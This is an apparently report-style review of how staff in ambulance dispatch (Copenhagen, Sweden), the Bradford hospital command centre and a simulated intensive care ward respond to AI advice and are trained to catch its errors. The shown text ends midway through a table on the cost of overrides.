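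In Vicente and Matute's task, it made no significant difference whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives. The AI showed a recommendation for every sample, so even a false negative put a wrong answer on the screen. In the Berlin study, which found that people respond separately to different failures, nothing appeared when the system missed a fault. This may explain why the results differ. For choosing practice cases, whether staff receive wrong advice or no advice may matter more than whether the error is a false positive or a false negative.

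Another approach is to teach people where an AI tool fails before they use it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that an earlier method for doing this did not work for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It proposes measuring such teaching by how well people can predict the model's errors, instead of by the combined accuracy of person and model. This measure is also useful for failure practice, because trainees can learn that a system fails without learning to predict when it will fail.

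A trainee who has learned only that a system fails may reject more of its advice, good and bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. One version of the interface made people more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling when it was right. They followed 77 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 35 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 68 per cent and 44 per cent under another version.

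Neither the Berlin experiments nor Skitka's crew experiment reported how often training led people to reject correct advice. The risk was probably small in Berlin, because failure practice made people look up more readings, which could confirm a correct diagnosis as well as expose a wrong one. A warning doesn't protect against this risk, because it gives people a reason to doubt the system but no new evidence about the case. Anyone testing a course should include correct recommendations and count how many the staff reject.

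### From students to professional staff

Almost all the participants in the training experiments were students. Comparisons of beginners and professionals suggest that wrong AI advice misleads professionals too, but less often. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of radiography students by 9.6 per cent and of qualified radiographers by 4.3 per cent. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors made errors on 66 per cent of the questions for which the AI gave a wrong label, compared with 75.5 per cent for people recruited online. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with a wider gap, in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80 to 20 per cent and of very experienced ones from 82 to 46 per cent.

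These comparisons concern how easily wrong advice misleads people, not how much they gain from training. Professionals might gain less from a warning because they have already heard it, as the Patriot soldiers had, but more from failure practice because they know the work well enough to recognise a wrong recommendation. The experiments cannot show whether either is true.

The experiments' short duration is a bigger problem than their use of students. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits which take months or years to form at work had only a few hours to form in their laboratory. The longest run of correct diagnoses in their experiments was 20, in about two hours. A call-taker may go for weeks without noticing an error, and nobody in these experiments practised on failures and then worked with a reliable system for that long. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*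 cites research in safety-critical jobs showing that skill retention depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and task complexity. The effects of one session of failure practice are unlikely to last for years.

The simulations also made checking unusually easy. In AutoCAMS, the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, and Skitka's students knew that their gauges were never wrong. Ambulance call-takers and Patriot crews often have much less information to check a system's advice against. Practising on failures is therefore most likely to work where staff have a second source of information and enough time to consult it, and may only make them more hesitant where they have neither.

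## Ambulance dispatch centres in Copenhagen and central Sweden

The experiments on failure practice lasted a few hours and mostly involved students. Two randomised trials have followed professional dispatchers who used AI advice on real emergency calls, for 16 months in Copenhagen and nearly four years in central Sweden. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and found no other randomised trials. Neither trial compared different kinds of training, but both recorded what staff did with the advice and estimated what would have happened if staff had always followed it.

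### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10 per cent with each minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises the cardiac arrest can send an ambulance and a doctor, and talk the caller through chest compressions. Copenhagen's dispatchers used to miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling emergency calls, and each encounters only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year.

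The ambulance service added software that transcribes each call and, every second, estimates the likelihood of cardiac arrest from patterns in the questions and answers. The estimate rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious. If the caller then mentions blue lips, the estimate passes a threshold and an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The developers made the software ignore background noise because an earlier version had misclassified passing buses and scraping chairs as the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest.

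*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of these alerts that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed or hid the alert. The researchers used a national register to find out which patients really had a cardiac arrest, and analysed 654 of the calls for those patients.

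| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrests the dispatcher recognised** | 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) | 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) |
| **Average time to recognition** | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| **Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions** | 64.8 per cent | 61.9 per cent |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both recognition rates are higher than the dispatchers' usual rate because the trial included only cardiac arrests the software had flagged, which were probably the easier ones. Across all 169,049 calls the software analysed, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests and the software recognised 85.0 per cent. The software was also faster. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert.

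The trial had little chance of detecting a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size by assuming that the software's advantage was 10 percentage points. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of the flagged arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, which would be most of the possible improvement.

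### Why four in five alerts were false

Cardiac arrests are so rare among emergency calls that a small error rate on the other calls produces more false alerts than true ones. In Copenhagen, the software flagged 85.0 per cent of arrests (its sensitivity) and left 97.4 per cent of other calls unflagged (its specificity).

1. Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software flagged 85.0 per cent of them, which gives about 944 true alerts and 166 missed arrests.
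2. The other 167,939 calls did not concern an arrest. The software wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of them, which gives about 4,366 false alerts.
3. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is therefore 944 divided by 5,310, or 17.8 per cent.

When dispatchers concluded that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8 per cent of the time. Their specificity was 99.6 per cent, only 2.2 points higher than the software's, but over this many calls the difference amounts to about 3,700 false alerts. For half its alerts to be true, the software would have needed a specificity of about 99.4 per cent at the same sensitivity. A later analysis of the Copenhagen software's errors, summarised by Lee and colleagues, put its positive predictive value at 17.1 per cent, so most of its alerts were still false.

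### Whether dispatchers were right to discount the alerts

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of the trial's researchers, suggests that dispatchers did not trust the software, perhaps because of its many false alerts. The dispatchers may have shown algorithm aversion, but the papers do not report the dispatchers' own reasons, and a simpler explanation is that the alerts seldom gave them useful information.

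Of the 2,661 alerts that the computer hid from dispatchers, only 32, or about one in 83, concerned an eligible arrest that the dispatcher then missed. Copenhagen had around 65 dispatchers, so each saw about 40 alerts on average during the trial, about 33 of them false. Most of the true alerts concerned arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. An alert for an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed came up about once for every two dispatchers in 16 months, so many dispatchers probably never saw one. Zicari and colleagues add that ambulance crews had no structured way of telling dispatchers what they had found. A dispatcher who dismissed a true alert might never have learned of the mistake.

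It was therefore reasonable to treat an alert as weak evidence, but not to ignore it. An alert raised the probability of a cardiac arrest from about one in 150 to more than one in six, and a dispatcher can quickly ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing.

Accounts of the protocol differ on whether dispatchers had to question the caller again after an alert. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers could ignore the alert or heed it by immediately sending an ambulance and a doctor. Zicari's and Amann's teams both write that dispatchers had to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing, and Amann's team adds that they could then disregard the alert. Under this second version, a dispatcher who dismissed a true alert after hearing reassuring answers would have followed the protocol correctly. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how often dispatchers repeated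 the questions, although that figure would help most in telling aversion from sound judgement. Dispatchers who saw an alert took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest, and the others took 22 seconds from the moment of the hidden alert. This timing fits either explanation, because those who saw the alert may have ignored it or may have spent the 20 seconds asking questions.

Asking the caller again does not always resolve the doubt, because some patients gasp after their heart has stopped and a caller can easily mistake this for normal breathing. The dispatcher's own questions can also trigger an alert, because they make the conversation sound more like other calls about cardiac arrest. Such an alert partly reflects the dispatcher's suspicion, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears.

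Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 that they missed with an alert on the screen and 32 that they missed while it was hidden. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about three a day and 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The increase would have been larger if dispatchers had not already sent a full emergency response in 2,764 of the 4,283 false alerts, presumably because many of those patients were seriously ill for other reasons.

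A city with spare ambulances may be able to absorb an increase of 2.7 per cent. But generally fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so recognising 54 more arrests would probably save only a few lives, and an ambulance sent on a false alert may reach someone else late. Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring dispatchers to follow the software. Amann and colleagues argue that, because the software doesn't explain its output, a dispatcher can only accept or reject it, and that accepting it in most cases would probably give the best outcome. They underrate the option of asking the caller more questions. Because four in five alerts are false, it makes more sense to teach dispatchers to question the caller again after every alert, and to send help unless the answers are clearly reassuring.

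During the trial, dispatchers could infer little from the absence of an alert, because the computer hid half the alerts and overloaded servers left a quarter of all calls unanalysed. This made it hard to become complacent about a blank screen. The service put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out. Once a service shows every alert, a blank screen becomes more reassuring. It should not reassure dispatchers on some calls, because the software missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a heavy dialect or were not in the room with the patient.

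### What the Copenhagen dispatchers had learned

The trial's lead researcher introduced the software at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training. The training covered the system, the research aims and the protocol for responding to an alert. During the pilot month that followed, the software showed every alert so that most dispatchers would see at least one before the trial began. The researcher stayed in the dispatch centre that month to answer questions.

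If alerts came as often in the pilot as in the trial, the average dispatcher saw about five, one of them correct. This gave staff a fair idea of how often the software was wrong, but almost no experience of it catching a cardiac arrest they were about to miss. Trainees in the Berlin experiments needed to see their aid fail because it was usually right. The Copenhagen dispatchers' aid was usually wrong, so they needed to practise on the unusual calls where it was right and the caller's answers were misleading. The service could have used its own calls for this, since it recorded them all.

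Blomberg and colleagues write that, "in hindsight, we should have provided more education to dispatchers", to improve compliance. Compliance is a poor goal for a course on this software, because dispatchers who simply obeyed the alerts would send ambulances on 28 unnecessary journeys for every additional arrest identified. Better measures would be how often dispatchers question callers again after an alert and how many arrests they still miss.

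Amann and colleagues propose a teaching module that would explain how the system works, what its accuracy figures mean in practice and how to respond to its recommendations. They want developers to write it while they are still designing a trial, so that researchers can act on staff criticism of it. They did not test the module. Its section on accuracy figures could be especially useful, because a dispatcher who takes "97.4 per cent specificity" to mean that the system is nearly always right will soon feel misled.

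### Choosing the next patient in Sweden

Dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions with about 500,000 inhabitants between them, often have several patients waiting when an ambulance becomes free. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software that recommends which patient should get it. The MADLAD trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024. It included only adults whom a nurse had already rated low priority, partly to limit the harm if the software was wrong.

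The dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. The software calculated a risk score for each patient from their age, the type of call, the nurse's structured questions and the free-text notes. In a random half of cases, it marked the patient with the highest score, and in the rest it kept the scores hidden. Either way, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, and then sent the ambulance.

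The researchers judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature into a measure of how ill someone is. Ambulance crews usually took these readings when they reached the patient. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied.

In 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3 per cent of the time with the software's advice and 62.5 per cent without it, or one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The odds of a correct choice (correct choices divided by incorrect ones) were 28 per cent higher with the advice (odds ratio 1.28). Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 per cent of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by about seven percentage points alone and by nearly 13 with the advice.

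The result is fragile. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.63, and the p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Spangler and colleagues estimated missing vital signs with a method that has a random element, and they warn that changing its random starting point can change whether the result is significant. They also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis.

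Dispatchers may also have tried to get around the randomisation. In 350 of the 1,845 comparisons they started, they ran another comparison with the same patients before sending an ambulance. The software had hidden its advice in 200 of those 350, more than chance would readily explain. The researchers had expected this and programmed the server to give the same answer when a dispatcher resubmitted the same patients, but adding another patient to the list still produced a new random assignment. Spangler and colleagues think the repeats are unlikely to have distorted the result, because the patients in the two groups were similar. Lee and colleagues nevertheless rate the trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

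If dispatchers did press the button again to see the advice, they were not averse to it. They also often followed it. They chose the patient the software recommended in 54.0 per cent of situations when they did not see the scores, and in 80.9 per cent when they saw the recommendation.

Several differences between the two systems probably explain why the Swedish advice changed more decisions than the Danish alerts. In Sweden, the available ambulance was going to someone anyway, so following the advice did not require an extra one. Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they were ready to use it, whereas a Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. The Swedish software was also usually right, while dispatchers on their own did only slightly better than chance at the same task.

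Its advice also cut the typical time between ticking the patients and sending the ambulance from 202 seconds to 96. Accuracy did not fall, although dispatchers may have spent less time discussing the patients with the nurses.

### Red and orange markers

Dispatchers overrode the software in about 19 per cent of situations. Their choices were correct 68.3 per cent of the time, and would have been correct 72.2 per cent of the time if they had never overridden it. Of the roughly 126 overrides, about 26 more made the choice worse than improved it. Some overrides may still have been justified, since a nurse can hear things on the telephone that NEWS does not measure.

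The software marked its advice as high confidence (red) or low confidence (orange) to help dispatchers decide when to follow it. About half the situations fell into each group. The colours were informative, but dispatchers hardly responded to them.

| | Red: high confidence | Orange: low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct if dispatchers had always followed the advice** | 78.5 per cent | 67.4 per cent |
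| **How often dispatchers did follow it** | 81.7 per cent | 80.3 per cent |

The trial included only a few hundred situations of each colour, so it could have missed a real difference in compliance of a few percentage points. But dispatchers clearly did not adjust their reliance much, even though the marker gave them a simple way to do so. A trial described below also tested confidence signals with doctors.

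Following orange advice four times in five was not in itself a mistake, because even that advice would have been correct more often than dispatchers were without help. The comparison is rough, since the situations were not the same. The serious errors were the overrides of red advice. Spangler and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have been correct 71.8 per cent of the time if they had followed every red marker and otherwise chosen as they did, almost as often as if they had followed all the advice. The calculation was unplanned and needs repeating, but it suggests a simple rule for training, under which dispatchers would use their own judgement on orange advice and override red advice only for a specific reason.

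It is unclear why the colours had so little effect. Red and orange often indicate urgency, so some dispatchers may have thought they described the patient. Others may have understood the colours but not known how much accuracy differed between them. They could not easily have learned this from experience, because an 11-point gap is hard to notice over scattered shifts, especially if nobody tells dispatchers which patient turned out to be sicker.

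The instructions to dispatchers that Spangler and colleagues describe mostly concerned how to run the trial. Dispatchers were told which situations to include, to leave out any that distance or conditions at the scene would decide, and to confer with the nurses before choosing. *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch*, Uppsala University Hospital's public registry entry for the trial, adds that staff were "encouraged but not required to comply". Spangler and colleagues' article mentions no session on when the software tends to be wrong or how much more accurate red advice is than orange. The trial therefore shows that a confidence marker did little without such teaching, but not whether it would do more with it.

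### Changes over nearly four years

Unlike laboratory experiments, the trial lasted long enough to show whether staff came to rely more or less on the software. Spangler and colleagues thought that dispatchers might follow the advice more often as it became routine, or less often as they saw mistakes in it. The odds that a dispatcher followed the advice fell by about 2 per cent a month, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

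That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers could not rule out a fall of 2 per cent a month, which would reduce compliance from, for example, 87 per cent to about 73 per cent over the whole trial. Compliance would be worth tracking in any centre that uses such a tool, because such a slow decline is easy to overlook from one month to the next.

The researchers also tested whether dispatchers learned from the software by checking whether their choices improved over time in situations where it hid its advice. Accuracy in these situations stayed the same, with an estimated monthly change of zero in the odds of a correct choice. Dispatchers therefore showed no sign of learning from the software or of losing their own skill. They still made many decisions without advice, which may have helped preserve that skill. Dispatchers in a centre that always shows advice would not get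 this practice.

### Newer dispatch systems

Most of the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review examined algorithms rather than the people who use them. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data. None of the 18 tested a way of training dispatchers to work with AI, though Lee and colleagues recommend such training and safeguards against automation bias.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that AI is still far from routine use in ambulance dispatch. Carey's figure of 42 per cent for American 911 centres seems to conflict with this, but it includes centres that were only evaluating a tool, and the review would have missed any commercial system whose users had published no study of it. Some centres may well be training their staff carefully without reporting how they do it or whether it works.

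Before building any software, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed a two-person dispatch team in Wales for *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*. The team, usually a clinician and an experienced allocator, monitors nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends specialist crews to about 15 incidents. The paper cites Copenhagen, where an accurate algorithm failed to improve decisions. The software there mostly flagged cardiac arrests that dispatchers would have recognised without it. For the Welsh team, the paper concludes that software would help most at the first of the three main steps in their decisions. If designers choose the right step, training has fewer problems to make up for.

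AI may also make it easier to practise for failures. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) is about training call-takers with generative AI, and Lee and colleagues describe a system in which language models simulate conversations between callers and dispatchers. An instructor could use simulated callers to rehearse situations that a Copenhagen dispatcher meets perhaps once in several years, such as a true alert while a relative insists that the patient is breathing normally.

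## The hospital command centre in Bradford

Staff in a hospital command centre have a better chance of catching a mistake on the screen than a dispatcher who doubts an alert, because they can telephone the ward or walk over and look, while the dispatcher can only ask the caller more questions. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened one of the first such centres in the National Health Service (NHS) in 2019. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) reports a publicly funded evaluation of the centre. The researchers watched staff at work for 78 hours, held 15 interviews in Bradford and four at a comparison hospital, and analysed patient records from both hospitals.

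The evaluation describes in detail how experienced staff dealt with data they did not fully trust. It did not compare kinds of training, so it cannot show which works best.

### What the screens show

A wall of large screens displays nine "tiles", which staff can also open on computers and phones elsewhere in the hospital.

| Tile | What it shows |
|---|---|
| **Capacity snapshot** | Free, occupied, dirty and blocked beds on each ward, with expected arrivals and discharges |
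| **Patient transfers** | Patients waiting to move, and the beds reserved for them |
| **Emergency department** | How full the department is, and which patients have waited too long |
| **Discharge tasks** | What remains to be done before a patient can go home |
| **Care progression** | Unfinished tasks that may be delaying a patient's care |
| **Patient deterioration** | Patients whose early warning scores are getting worse |
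| **Right patient, right place** | Patients on a ward outside the specialty they need |
| **Ward link** | All alerts, tasks and risks for one ward |
| **COVID-19** | Numbers of COVID-19 patients and the resources they need |

The command centre's software, supplied by GE HealthCare, collects data about every three minutes from the electronic patient record and other hospital systems, then applies fixed rules to raise alerts. For example, the transfers tile flags a move as stalled if a patient has had a clean bed assigned for 30 minutes and has not moved into it. The deterioration tile uses NEWS2, an updated version of the score in the Swedish dispatch trial. Johnson and colleagues describe no machine learning in the tiles, although the hospital's owner announced the project under the headline *Trust to launch Europe’s first AI-powered hospital command centre*.

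The capacity snapshot comes closest to prediction. It combines each patient's expected discharge date with other criteria, such as whether the patient is medically fit, to list who should go home that day. Ward staff have to keep those dates current, so the forecast's accuracy depends on their record-keeping. To supervise this system, staff mainly need to know how ward entries produce the numbers on the wall display and how missing entries affect them.

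### Who works there and what they decide

When the evaluation began, 22 people worked in the command centre, which runs day and night in 12-hour shifts. Senior nurses called clinical site matrons lead each shift. They work alongside staff who coordinate patient flow, transport and a "virtual ward" of low-risk patients who have gone home but still need tests. The medical director, an emergency consultant, is there two days a week.

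The team matches waiting patients to beds, sends extra staff to wards under pressure and chases delays. When a matron sees an empty bed on the capacity tile while patients wait in the emergency department, they read the patients' notes to find out why nobody has used it, and may ring the ward to ask. Much of this work is negotiation, because wards in British hospitals are used to running their own affairs. An override might therefore mean leaving an apparently free bed empty because the ward has explained why it cannot take anyone.

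### Effects on patients and records

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in a measure before a change and tests whether the measure departs from that trend afterwards. Their data, from January 2018 to August 2021, included 203,807 emergency admissions in Bradford. A general drive to improve patient flow began in July 2018, the first tiles arrived in May 2019, and the centre went fully live in December 2019. The table compares the six months before the programme with the 17 months after the centre went live.

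| Bradford | Before | After | Estimated change (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths among emergency admissions** | 1.5% | 1.7% | −1.3 points (−1.8 to −0.7) |
| **Readmissions within 72 hours** | 8.2% | 6.8% | −2.0 points (−3.0 to −1.0) |
| **Sepsis after surgery** | 3.8% | 3.6% | +1.3 points (−0.3 to 2.9) |
| **Average length of stay** | 77.2 hours | 96.7 hours | −1.7 hours (−10.3 to 6.9) |
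| **Wait for emergency treatment** | 2.0 hours | 1.2 hours | −0.2 hours (−0.4 to 0.1) |
| **Emergency records with no treatment date** | 33.6% | 53.5% | +21.5 points (10.4 to 32.5) |

The estimated changes allow for earlier trends and the COVID-19 pandemic, so some differ in direction from the changes in the raw averages. The estimated fall in deaths of 1.3 percentage points may be unreliable, because only 1.5 per cent of these patients died to begin with and the model had only six months of earlier data to project from. Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, applied the same model to the comparison hospitals in nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield and estimated that deaths there also fell by 1.3 points.

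Readmissions fell in Bradford while they roughly doubled in the comparison hospitals. But Bradford's average had already dropped to 6.8 per cent during the patient flow drive, before any tile was in use, and it barely moved afterwards. When the researchers counted only the technology as the intervention, they found no significant effect on deaths, readmissions or sepsis.

The comparison is weaker than the researchers had planned. Managers from the comparison hospitals visited Bradford and set up a similar centre, so any benefit may have appeared at both sites. The pandemic also began a few months after Bradford's centre went live and greatly changed how hospitals ran.

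Johnson and colleagues blame the pandemic for the worse record-keeping too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of emergency records without a treatment date had already risen from about 30 per cent in January 2018 to 67 per cent in February 2020. The researchers also traced most of the data problems to how records were extracted for research, so these figures may not reflect what staff saw on the tiles.

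GE HealthCare, the supplier, gives a more favourable account. Its *Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS FT Command Centre* reports that the trust rose from 119th to fifth among 140 NHS hospital trusts. Other factors may have affected the ranking, so it does not isolate the effect of the command centre. Mebrahtu, McInerney and Benn (2023), in *The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality*, advise hospitals not to assume that a command centre will improve either.

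### When the screen and the ward disagreed

Command centre staff seldom relied on a tile alone. They rang wards for COVID-19 figures, and when a researcher asked why these were not on the system, a matron replied, "we need an up to date figure". They carried paper forms on their rounds to record which patients had actually moved. One senior staff member used a special form to compare the tile's numbers with live data from another system.

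They could also detect errors without leaving the room. At one meeting, a senior clinician reported that 24 patients were past their expected discharge dates and 62 had no date, so the capacity tile "cannot be accurate". The clinician could tell this without knowing the true number of free beds, because they knew which data the tile used and saw that much of it was missing. A course could teach this check in a few minutes.

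Sometimes staff used a tile to check a ward's account. If a ward refused a new patient because its existing patients were too ill, the team could look up those patients' early warning scores. If only one patient had a high score, they would ask whether the real problem was patients who needed a lot of physical care. The answer helped them decide whether to send a registered nurse or a healthcare assistant. This is better than believing only the screen or only the ward, because the screen may be right about how ill the patients are and the ward may be right about how much care they need.

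In another case, a matron visiting the emergency department heard about a patient whose vital signs were acceptable but who did not look well. By the time the matron checked again, the patient was in intensive care. A score based on vital signs would have given little warning.

Johnson and colleagues do not count how often staff overrode a tile, or how often they were right to do so. Their examples show staff checking carefully, but not whether staff trusted the tiles as much as their accuracy warranted. The hospital had wanted a single, reliable picture of its operations, but the team had to spend time validating data and working around faults. Staff made little use of the care progression tile, partly because of poor data, and some emergency staff ignored their tile because another system already gave them the same information.

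The frequent errors may have helped keep staff alert, as seeing the aid fail did for the Berlin students. Bradford's staff saw failures every day without anyone planting them. If the data improve, managers may have to plant errors to keep staff alert.

### How staff learned the system

The researchers began observing about a year and a half after the centre went live, so they relied on staff's memories of the early training. The hospital introduced the tiles gradually over several months, which gave the team time to get used to them. Each tile had an "owner" with expertise in the relevant clinical area, who worked with the developers on its design. Training material explained what the tiles showed and suggested actions to take.

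Programme leads told the researchers more than once that the team needed experienced staff who understood what the numbers meant on a ward. The matrons' skill at spotting bad data may have come mostly from years of nursing. The evaluation cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the course. A hospital that copied the course but hired less experienced people might get a different result.

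The command centre also changed the work of staff outside it. Ward staff had to update records promptly and in the way the software required. Nurses had found a quick way of recording transfers that did not trigger the right message, so the display of free beds was wrong. The hospital had to teach them the correct method. Training on the records system and on the purpose of the centre had reached too few of these staff. Hospital-wide sessions began in December 2019, but the pandemic soon interrupted them and they did not resume until May 2021.

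Some of the bad data had causes other than a lack of knowledge. Interviewees suggested that some ward staff delayed updating records because they knew that the command centre would quickly send them another patient. Others felt watched, and one manager thought ward staff probably saw the system as "a big stick". More software training would do little about this, because even nurses who understand the tile well have a reason to report a free bed late if they expect it to bring them more work.

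The four months after the training sessions resumed are the closest thing to a test of the training. The share of emergency records without a treatment date fell from 53.5 to 14.7 per cent, but the share without the time a clinician first saw the patient rose from 20.8 to 28.5 per cent. The hospital was also giving wards remote access to the tiles and recovering from the pandemic, so these figures don't show whether the training caused either change.

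*Implementation of a digital coordination centre in a hospital*, an interview study, reports similar problems at another hospital: inaccurate data, confusion about roles and staff who felt under surveillance. Participants suggested more training, clearer roles and better ways of giving feedback. The overlap suggests that the problems are not unique to Bradford, but neither study tested whether training would solve them. Paterson, Chari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres*, found 73 papers on such centres, but write that design for their human users "is only starting to be addressed".

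Command centres are spreading and may come to rely more on prediction. GE HealthCare (2026) announced that its command centre was operating at three hospitals in Melbourne. Johnson and colleagues' review lists a centre at Humber River Hospital in Canada that already uses predictive analytics, and *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* concerns forecasts of how many patients will leave. Staff cannot check a forecast of tomorrow's discharges by walking to the ward, as a matron can with a count of free beds. They would need to see how past forecasts turned out and learn on which wards and days the forecasts tend to be wrong.

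## Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

The Bradford researchers did not count how often staff were right to override a screen, and this would be hard to establish in a working hospital. It is much easier in an experiment, where researchers can plant a wrong recommendation (a "seeded error") and see who catches it. Several teams have done this with doctors, including some who had taken a course on AI.

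### Sepsis doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors at Imperial College London. Each doctor worked alone in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had to set the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

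The doctor first examined the patient, chose the doses and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed doses that were presented as an AI system's recommendations but had been written by the researchers. The doctor could revise the prescription, and then had to say whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its own doses automatically. Each doctor saw six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were far too high or too low, such as a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

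Over 228 trials, the doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent if it includes cases where doctors asked for senior help, since a senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose. In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare this 92 per cent with the 29 per cent for safe recommendations, which makes the doctors look more discerning than they were, because the 29 per cent leaves out requests for help. Doctors wanted help after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure would be between 36 and 65 per cent.

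Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, and senior doctors in 28 per cent. The two groups stopped similar shares of the unsafe recommendations. Asking for help is easy to teach, but it works only if somebody senior is on shift and has time to answer.

Refusing a dangerous dose did not mean that the doctor had ignored it. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the system's, as a fraction of the gap between the two:

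influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who planned to give 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25, having moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Some doctors may therefore have rejected an extreme dose but still moved towards it. It is somewhat reassuring that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

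### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. They looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. However, they did not pay more attention to the explanations on that screen, which included a list of the measurements that had supposedly influenced the advice most. They also did not look back more often at the chart or the monitor.

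Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors did not try to work out what was wrong with the advice, which may be too harsh. The doctors had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and had already chosen a dose, so they could recognise an absurd recommendation without checking the chart again. An ambulance dispatcher who gets an alert halfway through a call is in a weaker position, because much of the evidence has yet to come.

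Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse then made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the treatment. The doctor's decision stayed the same in 95 per cent of these cases, but two doctors, both junior, gave way and let an unsafe treatment go ahead. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the points the nurse raised (the technology's benefits, its limitations and the law) could have prevented this, though they did not test one.

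Most of the conditions in Festor and colleagues' study favoured the doctors. The errors were extreme by design, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the share that doctors caught. The doctors had one patient at a time, about seven minutes for each and no pressure to hurry. They knew that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, which gave them good reason to be careful. People do worse when errors are plausible. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they gave them lower trust ratings on average.

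### The cost of overrides

Suppose a system like the one in the simulation gave a hospital 1,000 recommendations, of which 5 per cent were unsafe. If doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | 50 unsafe recommendations | 950 safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor stops the system** | 42 | 276 |
| **Doctor lets it proceed** | 8 | 674 |

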